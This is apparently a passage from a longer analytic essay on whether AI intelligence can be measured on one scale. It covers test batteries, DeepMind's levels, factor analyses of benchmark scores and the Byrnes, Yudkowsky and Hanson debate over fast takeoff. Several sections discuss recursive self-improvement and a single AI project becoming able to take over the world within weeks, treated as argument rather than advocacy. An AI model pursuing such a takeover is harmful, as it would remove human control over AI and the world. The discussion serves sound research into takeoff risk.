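These scores are now old, so a score of 57% is weak evidence about AI at the end of 2026. In August 2026 the Hendrycks and colleagues project page still listed only these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the same figures in November.

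The total can also hide a serious weakness. GPT-5 scores zero for storing long-term memories, and a system with that gap could still score 90% overall. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether such a system is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem, comparing the gap to amnesia, and recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. If that is right, adding up the scores is the wrong calculation. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give weak parts more weight. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero, because each scores zero for storing memories. Depending on the calculation, the same test results can show AI more than doubling its intelligence in two years or making no progress. *A Coherence-Based Measure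 of AGI* (2025) also objects to the simple average.

### When the weights decide the winner

Hendrycks and colleagues use equal weights but say that others could be reasonable. The choice of weights can change which system ranks higher. In the example from the discussion of ranking, one system scores 90 on mathematical proofs and 30 on negotiation, while the other scores 50 and 60. The first has the higher average under equal weights, but the second does if negotiation counts twice as much as proofs.

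| Weight on proofs | Weight on negotiation | System with 90 and 30 | System with 50 and 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 75 | 52.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 60 | 55 |
| 43% | 57% | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| 25% | 75% | 45 | 57.5 |

The two systems swap ranks when the weight on proofs falls below three-sevenths, or about 43%, even though neither system has changed. We couldn't find the right weights by further testing, because they depend on what the ranking is for. Someone worried about automated AI research would put most of the weight on proofs, while someone worried about political manipulation would put most of it on negotiation.

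No set of weights puts GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 does at least as well on all ten abilities. If each generation of machines were at least as good as the last at everything, people could agree that intelligence was rising without agreeing on weights. They still couldn't agree on how fast it was rising, because that depends on the weights. GPT-5's score would be two and a half times GPT-4's if only mathematics counted, but the same as GPT-4's if only speed counted.

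### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

Google DeepMind has tried to describe progress without a single total. In 2023 its researchers proposed Levels of AGI, which classify a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the upper levels:

- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
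- Expert: at the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Virtuoso: at the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

A general system has to reach the standard on most tasks, while a narrow one can reach it in a single field. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, for example, counts as a narrow virtuoso. As general systems, the AI systems of around 2024 reached only "emerging", the level below competent.

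The levels left open which tasks to use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose them. Shane Legg, who published the formula for universal intelligence with Hutter in 2007, is a co-author. The paper lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generating output, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. An AI and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same unpublished tests under the same conditions. The resulting profile would give, for each faculty, the percentage of people the AI outperforms.

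This list differs from that of Hendrycks and colleagues, although both groups drew on research into human minds. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as a tenth of intelligence, while Burnell and colleagues treat it separately because it depends partly on hardware. Burnell and colleagues call their framework a starting point, and the profiles they publish are for imaginary systems. They found large gaps in the existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build new tests.

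A profile of separate scores avoids arbitrary weights, but it can't rank most pairs of systems. If one AI outperforms 95% of people at reasoning and 40% at social cognition, and another outperforms 70% at both, the profile doesn't determine which is more intelligent. For many purposes, it is right to leave them unranked. But a takeoff argument that compares each machine with its successor needs a ranking, so it can rely on profiles only if the successor is better at every ability measured.

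### Above human level

Tests based on human performance give the takeoff argument a measurable starting point, which universal intelligence couldn't, but none of them could measure a system a thousand times as intelligent as a person. Hendrycks and colleagues' score stops at 100%, the level of a highly proficient adult. A percentile stops rising once an AI has outperformed everyone in the sample, so an AI that multiplies numbers slightly faster than the best person gets the same result as one that does it a million times faster. ARC-AGI-3 gives no extra credit on a level once an AI is 15% more efficient than the human standard. ARC Prize could remove that limit, but scores would still have a ceiling, because a maze takes a minimum number of moves however clever the player is.

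The battery is the broader of the two measures, but a higher total score doesn't necessarily mean a system is better at AI research. Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from vision and hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "recursive AI", for a system that can carry out all AI research and development by itself, and they allow that such systems could arrive before or after AGI. So, by their account, a machine could start a takeoff with a score below 100%, or reach 100% without being able to start one.

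Learning efficiency has a better claim to be a cause of research ability. Large experiments in AI are expensive, and a system that learned more from each one would need fewer of them. (This is different from the computational efficiency in the growth models that Ord describes, which is about getting more work out of the same chips. An AI could become ten times cheaper to run and still need just as many examples.)

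But a machine can also become good at research without scoring well on Chollet's formula. An AI that had absorbed every published paper on machine learning and practised on millions of simulated experiments might score poorly for learning efficiency and still design a better successor than any human could. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes today's reasoning models in similar terms. They can automate a field if they already know it well and can check their answers exactly, but extending them to another field takes more data and more ways of checking.

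## Do AI systems show a general factor of their own?

AI systems do show a general factor, and it is stronger than the human one. When researchers treat AI models as the test-takers, models that do well on one benchmark nearly always do well on the others. This is what we would expect if, as Tredoux suggests, generality comes partly from the tasks themselves. But a group of AI models differs from a psychologist's sample of people. Some models are years newer than others, most learned from much the same text, and developers often prepare them for the kinds of test they will take. Each of these could produce a general factor even if the models had no general ability.

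### Models as test-takers

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates to leave 591. Each had taken 12 tests of mathematics, reading, common-sense reasoning and subjects such as law and medicine. Every correlation between tests was positive, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with the paper's figure of 40 to 50% for people.

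The tests explain part of that difference. Nine of the twelve used questions from one benchmark, MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects, and none tested spatial ability. AI benchmarks can also be very long, because models don't get tired. Random error lowers the measured correlation between tests, and longer tests have less of it. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63.

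Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning mastery of what the models were trained on, and they don't claim to have found artificial general intelligence. Krakauer later cited their study as evidence for achievement, a stronger conclusion than they drew. Chollet similarly distinguishes intelligence from skill that developers can produce by adding training data or built-in knowledge.

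Krakauer studied how the factor changes over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores were missing. Only 19 models had results on the same five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. For those models the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. He then dropped the science benchmark and split the models by period:

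| Period | Models | First component's share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer describes a rise and fall of G, the general factor, in AI systems. In his account, all developers trained bigger models on more text until early 2024, and every ability improved together. Developers then began to specialise, for example in reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

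The last figure provides almost no evidence, because it comes from four models. With so few, some weighted sum of the scores will always seem to explain much of the variation. Random scores for four models on four tests would give a first component of about 60% on average. The fall from 92% to 80% is better supported, but it still depends on groups of eight and seven models, and Krakauer describes his conclusions as provisional. He found no statistically reliable second factor in any group large enough to check.

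He also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs. After he subtracted the first component from the five benchmark scores, seven of the ten correlations became negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten. He infers that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks count almost equally in the component, so each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero, and a positive remainder on one test must be offset by negative ones elsewhere. That alone gives an average correlation of −0.25 (−1 divided by one less than the number of tests). The correlations that stayed positive are more informative, including those between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and programming (0.53).

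### Later models are better at everything

Suppose that six models take a test of mathematics and a test of translation:

| Released | Model | Mathematics | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A | 20 | 30 |
| 2023 | B | 30 | 20 |
| 2024 | C | 50 | 60 |
| 2024 | D | 60 | 50 |
| 2025 | E | 80 | 90 |
| 2025 | F | 90 | 80 |

Across all six models, the correlation between the two tests is 0.92, but only because scores on both rose over time. Within each year, the model that was better at mathematics was worse at translation. The correlation is not strong evidence of a general ability, because it would be the same if separate teams had worked on the two skills independently.

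Several researchers have tried to remove this effect. Krakauer subtracted the score expected from each model's release date. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did the same for newer models, using a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The snapshot had complete results on twelve benchmarks for 96 configurations, where one model at two reasoning settings counts as two. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for model size instead of release date, measuring size by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training).

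| Study | What it measured | Before | After | Allowing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | First component's share of all variance | 90% | 77% | Release date |
| Zhu | First factor's share of the variance the tests have in common | 74.5% | 59.6% | Release date |
| Kearns | Average correlation between tests | 0.64 | 0.48 | Model size |

The general factor shrinks each time but does not disappear. Zhu's estimate of the shrinkage is very uncertain, with a 95% interval that runs from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5. Still, in all three results, models of the same age or size tend to be good or bad at many things together, so the example of the six models is too extreme.

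Zhu points out that newer models have better data, algorithms and training, so adjusting for the date removes real progress. That progress matters to the takeoff argument, which is about successive generations of machines. Successive generations of AI models have improved at many things at once, but we can't tell from the trend whether one change or many caused the improvement.

### Shared data and familiar tests

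Adjusting for release date does not solve the other two problems. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text that cover law, history and arithmetic. A developer with a larger or cleaner collection would get a model that is better at all three, even if knowing more law did not improve its arithmetic. The text would then produce a general factor in the same way as Thomson's dice, which produced one because many tests counted the same dice.

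Developers also know which benchmarks people watch. A rich company can improve its model on each of them separately, while a small one can't afford to work on any. A factor analysis of the two companies' models would produce a general factor that reflected their budgets rather than a general ability.

A study free of these problems would compare models released within a few months of one another by developers who used different training data. Its tests would be new, unlike anything the developers had prepared for, and would cover vision and practical work as well as text. No study has met all of these conditions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, proposes one part of such a study in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. It suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether the scores follow general capability.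 But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell what would be unusual for them.

Zhu ran a similar test on twelve existing benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or tasks that an AI agent carries out with tools. He hid each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. The plain average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, but the advantage reversed under a different family of statistical methods. A single number is therefore a very good guide to how a model will do on one more benchmark of a familiar kind. It might predict scores on an unfamiliar kind much less accurately, because the other three work benchmarks stayed in the data when he predicted the fourth.

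### Counting the factors

Researchers don't always find one factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors among 29 models and 27 tasks. Zhu mentions a later study that found eight among 60 models and 44 benchmarks, and explains that the number of factors depends on both the data and the rule for when to stop counting.

The result can also depend on the scale of the scores. Kearns first used plain percentages on 19 language and reasoning tasks and found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. He then stretched the scale near its ends, reasoning that the last few points on a test are the hardest to gain. In the simplest version, going from 98% to 99% counts for about 18 times as much as going from 50% to 51%. The dominant factor split into two large ones, which accounted for 41%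 and 37% of the shared variance. Kearns presents the split as a benefit of a model that includes both the new scale and the size of each AI, but his results show nearly the same split with the new scale alone. When Zhu made a similar conversion on his data, the first factor's share rose to 92%.

A strong factor can also appear in a much narrower field. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models on creative tasks in six domains, including storytelling, and found a "c-factor" that accounted for 81.5% of the variance. The factor remained after the researchers controlled for scores on one reasoning test, a set of letter-string puzzles. This is a fairly weak check because a single test captures only part of general capability. The c-factor could be a separate creative ability or the same general factor.

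### What is left when the general component is gone

Epoch AI publishes a general factor for AI models, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number per model. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that converts a model's index value into an expected score, so models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. Old models fail the new benchmarks and new models get nearly everything right on the old ones, so no single benchmark could compare models across the whole range.

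The argument for measuring AI systems' general ability with a single number is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, compared with 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. It warns that these correlations are partly due to models improving over time, since a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 one on almost any test.

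The index doesn't solve the problem of scale. Epoch sets the index's units by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so its zero is as arbitrary as that of Celsius. Lewis compares the index to IQ, where the statistical model determines the size of each step and a rise from 85 to 100 needn't be the same increase in intelligence as one from 115 to 130.

The first component Epoch found in the same collection of scores accounted for about half of the variance, far less than Krakauer's 90%. Epoch estimated missing scores, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But its tests are also much more varied, and some require models to watch videos, operate a computer or play a factory-building game. Using only five text benchmarks may make models look more uniform than they are.

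The second component was only borderline significant, but it had a clear pattern. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks (long jobs with many steps) and comparatively bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI. Epoch thinks this reflects Anthropic's choice to concentrate on coding agents. Without a similar effort on advanced mathematics, its models were not exceptional at it.

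### Strong overall, weak in places

The test batteries used in the factor studies leave out much of what models are bad at. Some of the models' oddest failures occur in vision, but Ilić and Gignac included no spatial tests, and Zhu dropped the only benchmark with images from his main analysis because too few models had been tested on it.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Google, consists of 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 families of four similar questions. Given several tries, the 18 models tested could solve nearly all of them, but they were much less consistent when they repeated a question or met a slightly changed version of it. Random errors would produce some inconsistency, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time. But the failures were concentrated in basic visual perception,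 where extra time to think helped little. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a collection of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can answer, also found consistent weaknesses.

Epoch suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the top models do badly on them. So these benchmarks are good evidence that there are gaps in the models' abilities, but poor evidence of how many cognitive tasks those gaps affect.

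*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single general factor in a factor analysis of 156 models on 10 benchmarks, but it also found that a model's score can change greatly with how a test is presented. The researchers gave ten leading models of 2025 three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening boxes that can't contain one. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only a picture of the boxes and 0.99 when it also got a text version, though the text contained no extra information.

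People and models also found different things hard. On Raven's matrices, people averaged 81% with the usual pictures. On a version with letters and symbols, a small group of volunteers scored about 44%, and the best models matched or beat them. The models did worse with pictures. If people find the symbols harder and models find the pictures harder, no single scale of difficulty is right for both. An index fitted to AI models would rate the symbol version as easier and so underrate people who failed it. A large first component among AI models does not solve this problem, which is serious for a measure that has to apply to both people and machines.

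An overall score can also hide how often a model makes up an answer instead of giving none. Suppose two models are each asked 100 factual questions. The first answers 60 correctly, makes up wrong answers to 20 and responds "I don't know" to the other 20. The second answers only 45 correctly but makes up just 2 answers and responds "I don't know" to the rest. The first gives more correct answers, but someone who can't check them would be better off with the second. An AI research assistant that makes up a fact in a fifth of its replies could cause researchers to waste a lot of expensive experiments, however high it ranks.

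### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think we should expect results like these. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they reject what they call the linear model, in which every intelligent being has a place on one scale from less intelligent to more. They apply this to the intelligence explosion, which is graphed with time on one axis and intelligence on the other. If intelligence has no linear order, they argue, whatever is growing exponentially on that graph can't be intelligence.

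One definition of intelligence, close to Legg and Hutter's, is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. An overall score would need a weight for every kind of goal and environment, and test batteries face the same difficulty. Someone could choose weights and give a system an intelligence score of 3.56, but another formula, about equally plausible, would give a very different number.

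Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow that a real, measurable ability underlying performance in many domains would partly rescue the linear model. They doubt that it exists, and cite the psychologist Howard Gardner for the view that different intellectual skills correlate poorly even in people. This doubt is the weakest step in their argument. The positive manifold is one of the best-replicated findings in psychology, and the correlations among AI benchmarks are even higher. With correlations that high, the choice of weights makes little difference to an overall score. In Zhu's data, the average correlation between benchmarks is 0.79. If one person averaged six of the twelve benchmarks and another averaged the other six, their overall scores would correlate at about 0.96, and their rankings would differ mainly where systems were closely matched.

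The argument is much stronger when the comparison is between people and machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human-like patterns of ability familiar intelligence and unfamiliar ones strange intelligence, and they regard AI as the strangest kind we have met. Their main example is the adversarial image, a picture changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make an AI mislabel it. The AI might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Critics have treated such mistakes as proof that the AI understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and that their mistakes would look just as ridiculous to a being that didn't. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that an AI has the other abilities that tend to accompany a high score in people.

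They also predict that AI is much more likely to keep a mixture of superhuman strengths and strange weaknesses than to surpass people at almost everything. That doesn't follow from the rest of their argument. An AI can work very differently from a human mind and still have its gaps filled one at a time, and some gaps have closed very quickly, as the one on ARC-AGI-3 did. Permanent blind spots wouldn't rule out a takeoff either. An AI that misreads pictures of boxes could still redesign its own training software, as long as that work doesn't depend on interpreting such pictures.

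### Can anyone raise the general factor?

A general factor across models can be used to rank most current models on the sort of work that benchmarks cover, and to predict how a model will do on another benchmark of that sort. It doesn't provide a scale with a true zero or show where people would score. The takeoff argument also requires the factor to be a cause, something that a developer or an AI could raise to make the AI better at everything.

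Epoch describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is increase it. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds. Spearman and Thomson disagreed in the same way about human test scores, which Spearman explained by a single cause and Thomson by many small ones. Correlations didn't settle that dispute, and more of them won't settle the question for machines.

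Epoch takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, and thinks developers' spending on industry-specific training data is better evidence. Even that isn't decisive, since training on one industry's tasks might also help with the others. The early success of language models is evidence against the contingent world, because training them simply to predict the next word of ordinary web text made them better than specialised systems at many language tasks.

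Model size is at least one known cause of the general factor. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of parameters and its general ability, and Kearns suspects that the dominant factor in such studies is mostly a stand-in for size. If so, the factor may not be a distinct mental ability, but a defender of fast takeoff could still welcome the finding, because developers can make models bigger. Ilić and Gignac cite an experiment that tested Google's PaLM 2 in four sizes, from about 4 billion to 16 billion parameters. Performance on 27 benchmarks generally rose with size, though unevenly. Because the experimenters varied the size themselves, this is evidence that size improves performance, not just that the two are correlated.

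But a machine would need more chips, electricity and data to make itself a hundred times larger, whereas the fastest versions of the takeoff argument rely on an AI finding better software for the hardware it has. Ilić and Gignac found the steepest gains below about 10 billion parameters, and they cite research showing that a bigger model needs proportionately more training text to make the most of its size.

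In the contingent world, a general factor could still rise quickly. Epoch sees no limit in principle to training models on everything, provided that investment keeps growing, but expects that developers would have to pay for every percentage point on every benchmark. AI systems could lower this cost by taking over the work of building training tasks. The factor would then rise as Thomson's cost-of-living index does, only because thousands of separate skills had improved. Skills that nobody had trained would not improve.

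Training one model on a single kind of work and then testing it on other kinds could distinguish the two views better than leaderboards can. If the deep view is right, teaching a model only to write code for training AI models should also make it better at reading medical scans and planning a negotiation.

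## Is there one general ability to improve, or many separate ones?

Test scores look much the same whether one ability produces them or many do, so people who disagree about takeoff also argue from how minds work and how they evolved. Yudkowsky suggests a small change to an ape's brain made our ancestors better at almost everything. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks human intelligence comes from a fairly simple learning algorithm that somebody will eventually find. Hanson and Pinker think a mind has many parts that do different jobs. If Yudkowsky and Byrnes are right, one discovery could make an AI better at nearly everything, whereas on Hanson and Pinker's view that would take a great many discoveries.

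### Apes and rocket engineers

The best evidence for a single ability comes from human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to find food, raise children and get on with one another in small groups. It did not select for a talent for chemistry. Yet Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, points out that humans went on to invent farming, science, computers and rockets with the same brain design.

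People can't have evolved a mental module for chemistry before chemistry existed, so they must do chemistry with abilities that evolved for other purposes. Those abilities must be quite general, because they are also enough for law, music and number theory. The human and chimpanzee lineages split only about six million years ago, which leaves little time for many complicated new mental abilities to have evolved one after another.

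The size of the change depends on what you count. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain and estimate about 28 billion in a chimpanzee's, a threefold difference. By comparison, OpenAI's GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. But the number of neurons can't be the whole explanation, because long-finned pilot whales have roughly twice as many neurons as people do in the neocortex, the part of the brain that people use for reasoning and language.

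Yudkowsky himself warns against treating brain size as a measure of intelligence. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection enlarges them only when the extra tissue helps survival and reproduction enough to make up for it. In *New report*, the post that announced his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he takes the growth of our ancestors' brains as evidence that extra brain tissue was becoming more valuable, presumably because the wiring was improving. He doesn't consider it direct evidence of how much intelligence a given increase in size brings.

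A larger brain might have become more valuable because brains were better wired, and also because there was more to learn. A child who grows up among skilled toolmakers gets more use from a large brain than a child who has to work everything out alone.

### Learning from other people

According to *Book Review*, an essay on Joseph Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist thinks humans owe their success mainly to cultural learning rather than general intelligence. The essay reports that without the tools and ready-made solutions we get from other people, our brains may not be much better than those of other primates at anything except social learning.

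In a 2007 study, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right on problems about space, quantity and cause. On social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, the children got about 74% right and the apes about a third. The children were very young, so this is better evidence about how human minds start out than about what adult minds can do.

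Henrich also describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in Australia. The Yandruwandha people there ate a fern called nardoo, which is harmful unless prepared properly. The explorers copied only part of the procedure and grew weaker the more they ate. They were intelligent and had a strong reason to solve the problem, but they could not quickly work out what the Yandruwandha had learned over many generations.

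*What Makes Us Smart* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) extends the idea to whole societies, which it calls collective brains. Political, legal and scientific institutions help groups reach better decisions by encouraging some ways of judging knowledge and discouraging others. The dates also favour a cultural explanation. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, farming for about 12,000 and modern science for about 400. For nearly all of that time, the brain by itself wasn't enough to produce science.

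Someone who believes in a single ability can accept all this, because being able to learn almost anything from others is itself a very general ability. Culture explains how knowledge accumulated, but not why one kind of brain can absorb all of it. A chimpanzee raised among people doesn't become a chemist, while a human child can become a chemist, a lawyer or a violinist.

Hanson agrees with Henrich about what culture did. In *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a 2014 post reprinted in the collection *Our Future*, he says that our mental modules aren't very different from those of other primates, but are different enough that we can pass on innovations, and that this ability let us outcompete those primates. He therefore accepts that a modest change in the brain had enormous consequences, but he doesn't think it made each individual mind enormously more capable.

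This matters for AI because language models learn from human culture from the start, so they already have access to a great deal of accumulated knowledge. If that access was what set humans apart from apes, we have less reason to expect another jump of that kind. AI systems might still gain a lot by learning from one another, since one system can copy everything it has learned to another, while people have to teach.

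Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has a different objection to using the comparison between apes and humans to predict a sudden jump in AI. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he argues that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the accumulation of culture. They are bad at technology partly because being slightly better at it never helped them much. They are much closer to us at the things evolution did select them for. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to improve abilities that people find useful, so they would probably build systems with a weak version of an important ability, and then a better one, long before they built one that surpassed everyone.

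Christiano's objection weakens the case for a sudden jump but not the case for a general ability. Evolution wasn't selecting humans for science either, which makes our ability to do it more remarkable. The ape comparison is therefore good evidence that one kind of mind can learn a vast range of skills. It is much weaker evidence about how quickly AI developers would improve such a mind from poor to excellent.

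### Byrnes's simple core

Byrnes thinks most of this generality comes from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. By his count, it consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. He believes the whole cortex runs more or less the same learning algorithm and starts out with random connections. The idea goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who found that the cortex has the same six layers throughout, arranged in vertical columns. According to *Towards Machine Intelligence* (2016), this might mean that all regions of the cortex perform similar operations. The vision and language areas would then differ mainly in the information they receive.

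Byrnes has a second argument, which doesn't depend on the cortex being so uniform. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the human genome. The genome has about three billion base pairs at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. A brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so genes can't specify them one by one. People must acquire most of the detail by learning.

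The genome argument rules out a brain with every adult skill built in, but it allows for many specialized modules. If each module took 100 kilobytes of the genome to describe, a thousand modules would take only 100 megabytes.

Nobody has shown how a single algorithm could do everything the cortex does. *Toward a Universal Cortical Algorithm* (2014) calls the idea extremely attractive, because such an algorithm would explain perception, thought and behaviour together, but found no theory that could clearly account for the cortex's full range of functions. Byrnes says much the same about the dozens of theories that existed in 2025, which disagree with one another and have produced only toy simulations. He takes this to mean that an important algorithm remains undiscovered, though a sceptic could equally conclude that no single algorithm exists.

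If the algorithm exists, Byrnes expects it to make separate development work for each new job unnecessary. Someone who wants to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot doesn't need a research project or a new subspecies of human. An ordinary person tries it and gets much better within a few hours. Byrnes expects a future AI to learn industrial design or robotics in the same way, and he doesn't expect language models ever to manage it. He offers some rough guesses about how this new kind of AI would develop:

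| | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Computing power for training a human-level system | About one gaming graphics card |
| Length of a training run | A couple of weeks, with the work spread over many chips |
| Research needed to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Time from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence | 0 to 2 years |

By comparison, he says that *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, involves millions of person-years of research over the same range of ability. His figure is so low because he thinks most of the work comes before an AI reaches that range. Language models become useful quickly because they imitate human writing. A brain-like AI would have to work its way up to human understanding from nothing, as the program AlphaZero did in board games. AlphaZero needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and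 very little more to go far beyond it.

The takeoff Byrnes describes doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, though he thinks that could speed it up. He believes Yudkowsky has put too much weight on AI doing AI research. Byrnes argues that by the time an AI is good enough to do that research, its skill will come from a general competence that extends to every other field. This would explain why skill at AI research comes with skill at everything else, which Good's argument doesn't explain. But Byrnes's argument works only if the general competence has a single source.

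An obvious objection is that someone would have found such a profitable algorithm by now if it existed. Byrnes admits that such late breakthroughs are rare in valuable technologies, but gives wheeled suitcases as an example. He also compares the search to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was unsolved when he wrote. He said that people's long failure to prove it didn't mean the proof had to be complicated. He expects language models to help with the search for his algorithm only about as much as earlier research tools such as Google did.

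A commenter under the Alignment Forum copy of *Foom and Doom 1* objects that even if intelligence has a simple core, turning it into working algorithms could take a long time. Language models are a good example. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) dates the transformer to 2017, chatbots to 2022 and models that reason step by step to 2024. The central idea was simple enough to explain in a short paper, but researchers spent seven years and enormous sums getting from there to reasoning models. (Alexander's own argument is that needing a new paradigm doesn't make human-level AI distant, because the new paradigm might differ only slightly from the present one.)

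Byrnes replies to a similar objection by asking what the slow part would be. He can't think of anything that would allow impressive early results but then hold the AI below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. This is a fair challenge, but it is hard to list the obstacles to building a machine when nobody knows how it works.

### A theory of being better

Hanson finds the search for a theory of intelligence faintly absurd, and parodies it in *The Betterness Explosion* (2011). He imagines that someone discovers a grand unified theory of betterness and uses it to become healthier, richer, more attractive and better organised, and also to improve the theory. After a few rounds, this person can start a better business, win elections or raise a better army, and soon rules the world, so it seems very important that the discoverer be nice.

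Hanson's joke works because nobody expects a general theory of betterness. What counts as better depends mostly on what people want, and better hair and better investments need not have the same cause. Hanson thinks that people who worry about an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" to mean little more than mental betterness. When we call a person, a company or a nation intelligent, we mean that it has many useful mental abilities. Making it more intelligent means improving many of them, and he knows of no quick way to do that.

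Hanson had made a similar comparison with cities a year earlier. New York's land is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised, but nobody understands in any depth why that organisation works so well. We don't worry that someone will discover a deep theory of cities, use it to build a vastly better one and conquer the world with the profits. Cities improve as people get many details right, and Hanson expects minds to improve the same way.

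But mental tasks have more in common than good hair and good investments do. Diagnosing an illness, pricing a house and understanding a sentence all involve predicting something from incomplete evidence, and a better method of prediction could help with all three. An AI could improve a mechanism that many tasks rely on, but betterness doesn't seem to involve one.

AIXI uses a mathematical theory of prediction, but that theory does not explain how to predict well with an ordinary computer. Hanson wants clearer signs that a powerful theory of intelligence exists before he takes the danger seriously, though he doesn't say such a theory is impossible. AIXI is evidence of a general theory, but not of a practical one.

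Hanson also makes an exception for someone drugged so heavily that they can hardly think. Removing the drug improves nearly all their mental abilities at once. He treats this as a special case because the restriction was artificial, but a natural restriction would work the same way. If poor memory limited an AI's programming, medical diagnosis and negotiation, one improvement to its memory would help with all three.

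### Thousands of modules

Hanson's 2014 post contains a more careful argument, directed at Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. His target is a single project that begins with a tiny share of the world's resources and becomes strong enough to take over the world within weeks. The argument goes like this:

1. Intelligence is ability at mental tasks, averaged over many tasks.
2. Most mental tasks use many modules.
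3. A system that does well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, and so does one that innovates well across that range.
4. To become a much better innovator, a system would need much better versions of all those modules.
5. That is far more innovation than one project could produce, even a project as large as those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets.
6. So one project couldn't improve its intelligence vastly faster than the rest of the world, which is already innovating as well as it can.

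Suppose there are 3,000 modules and a major improvement to each takes ten person-years, or 30,000 person-years in total. A project with 1,000 staff would need thirty years. If the rest of the world had 100,000 people doing the same work, they could finish in under four months.

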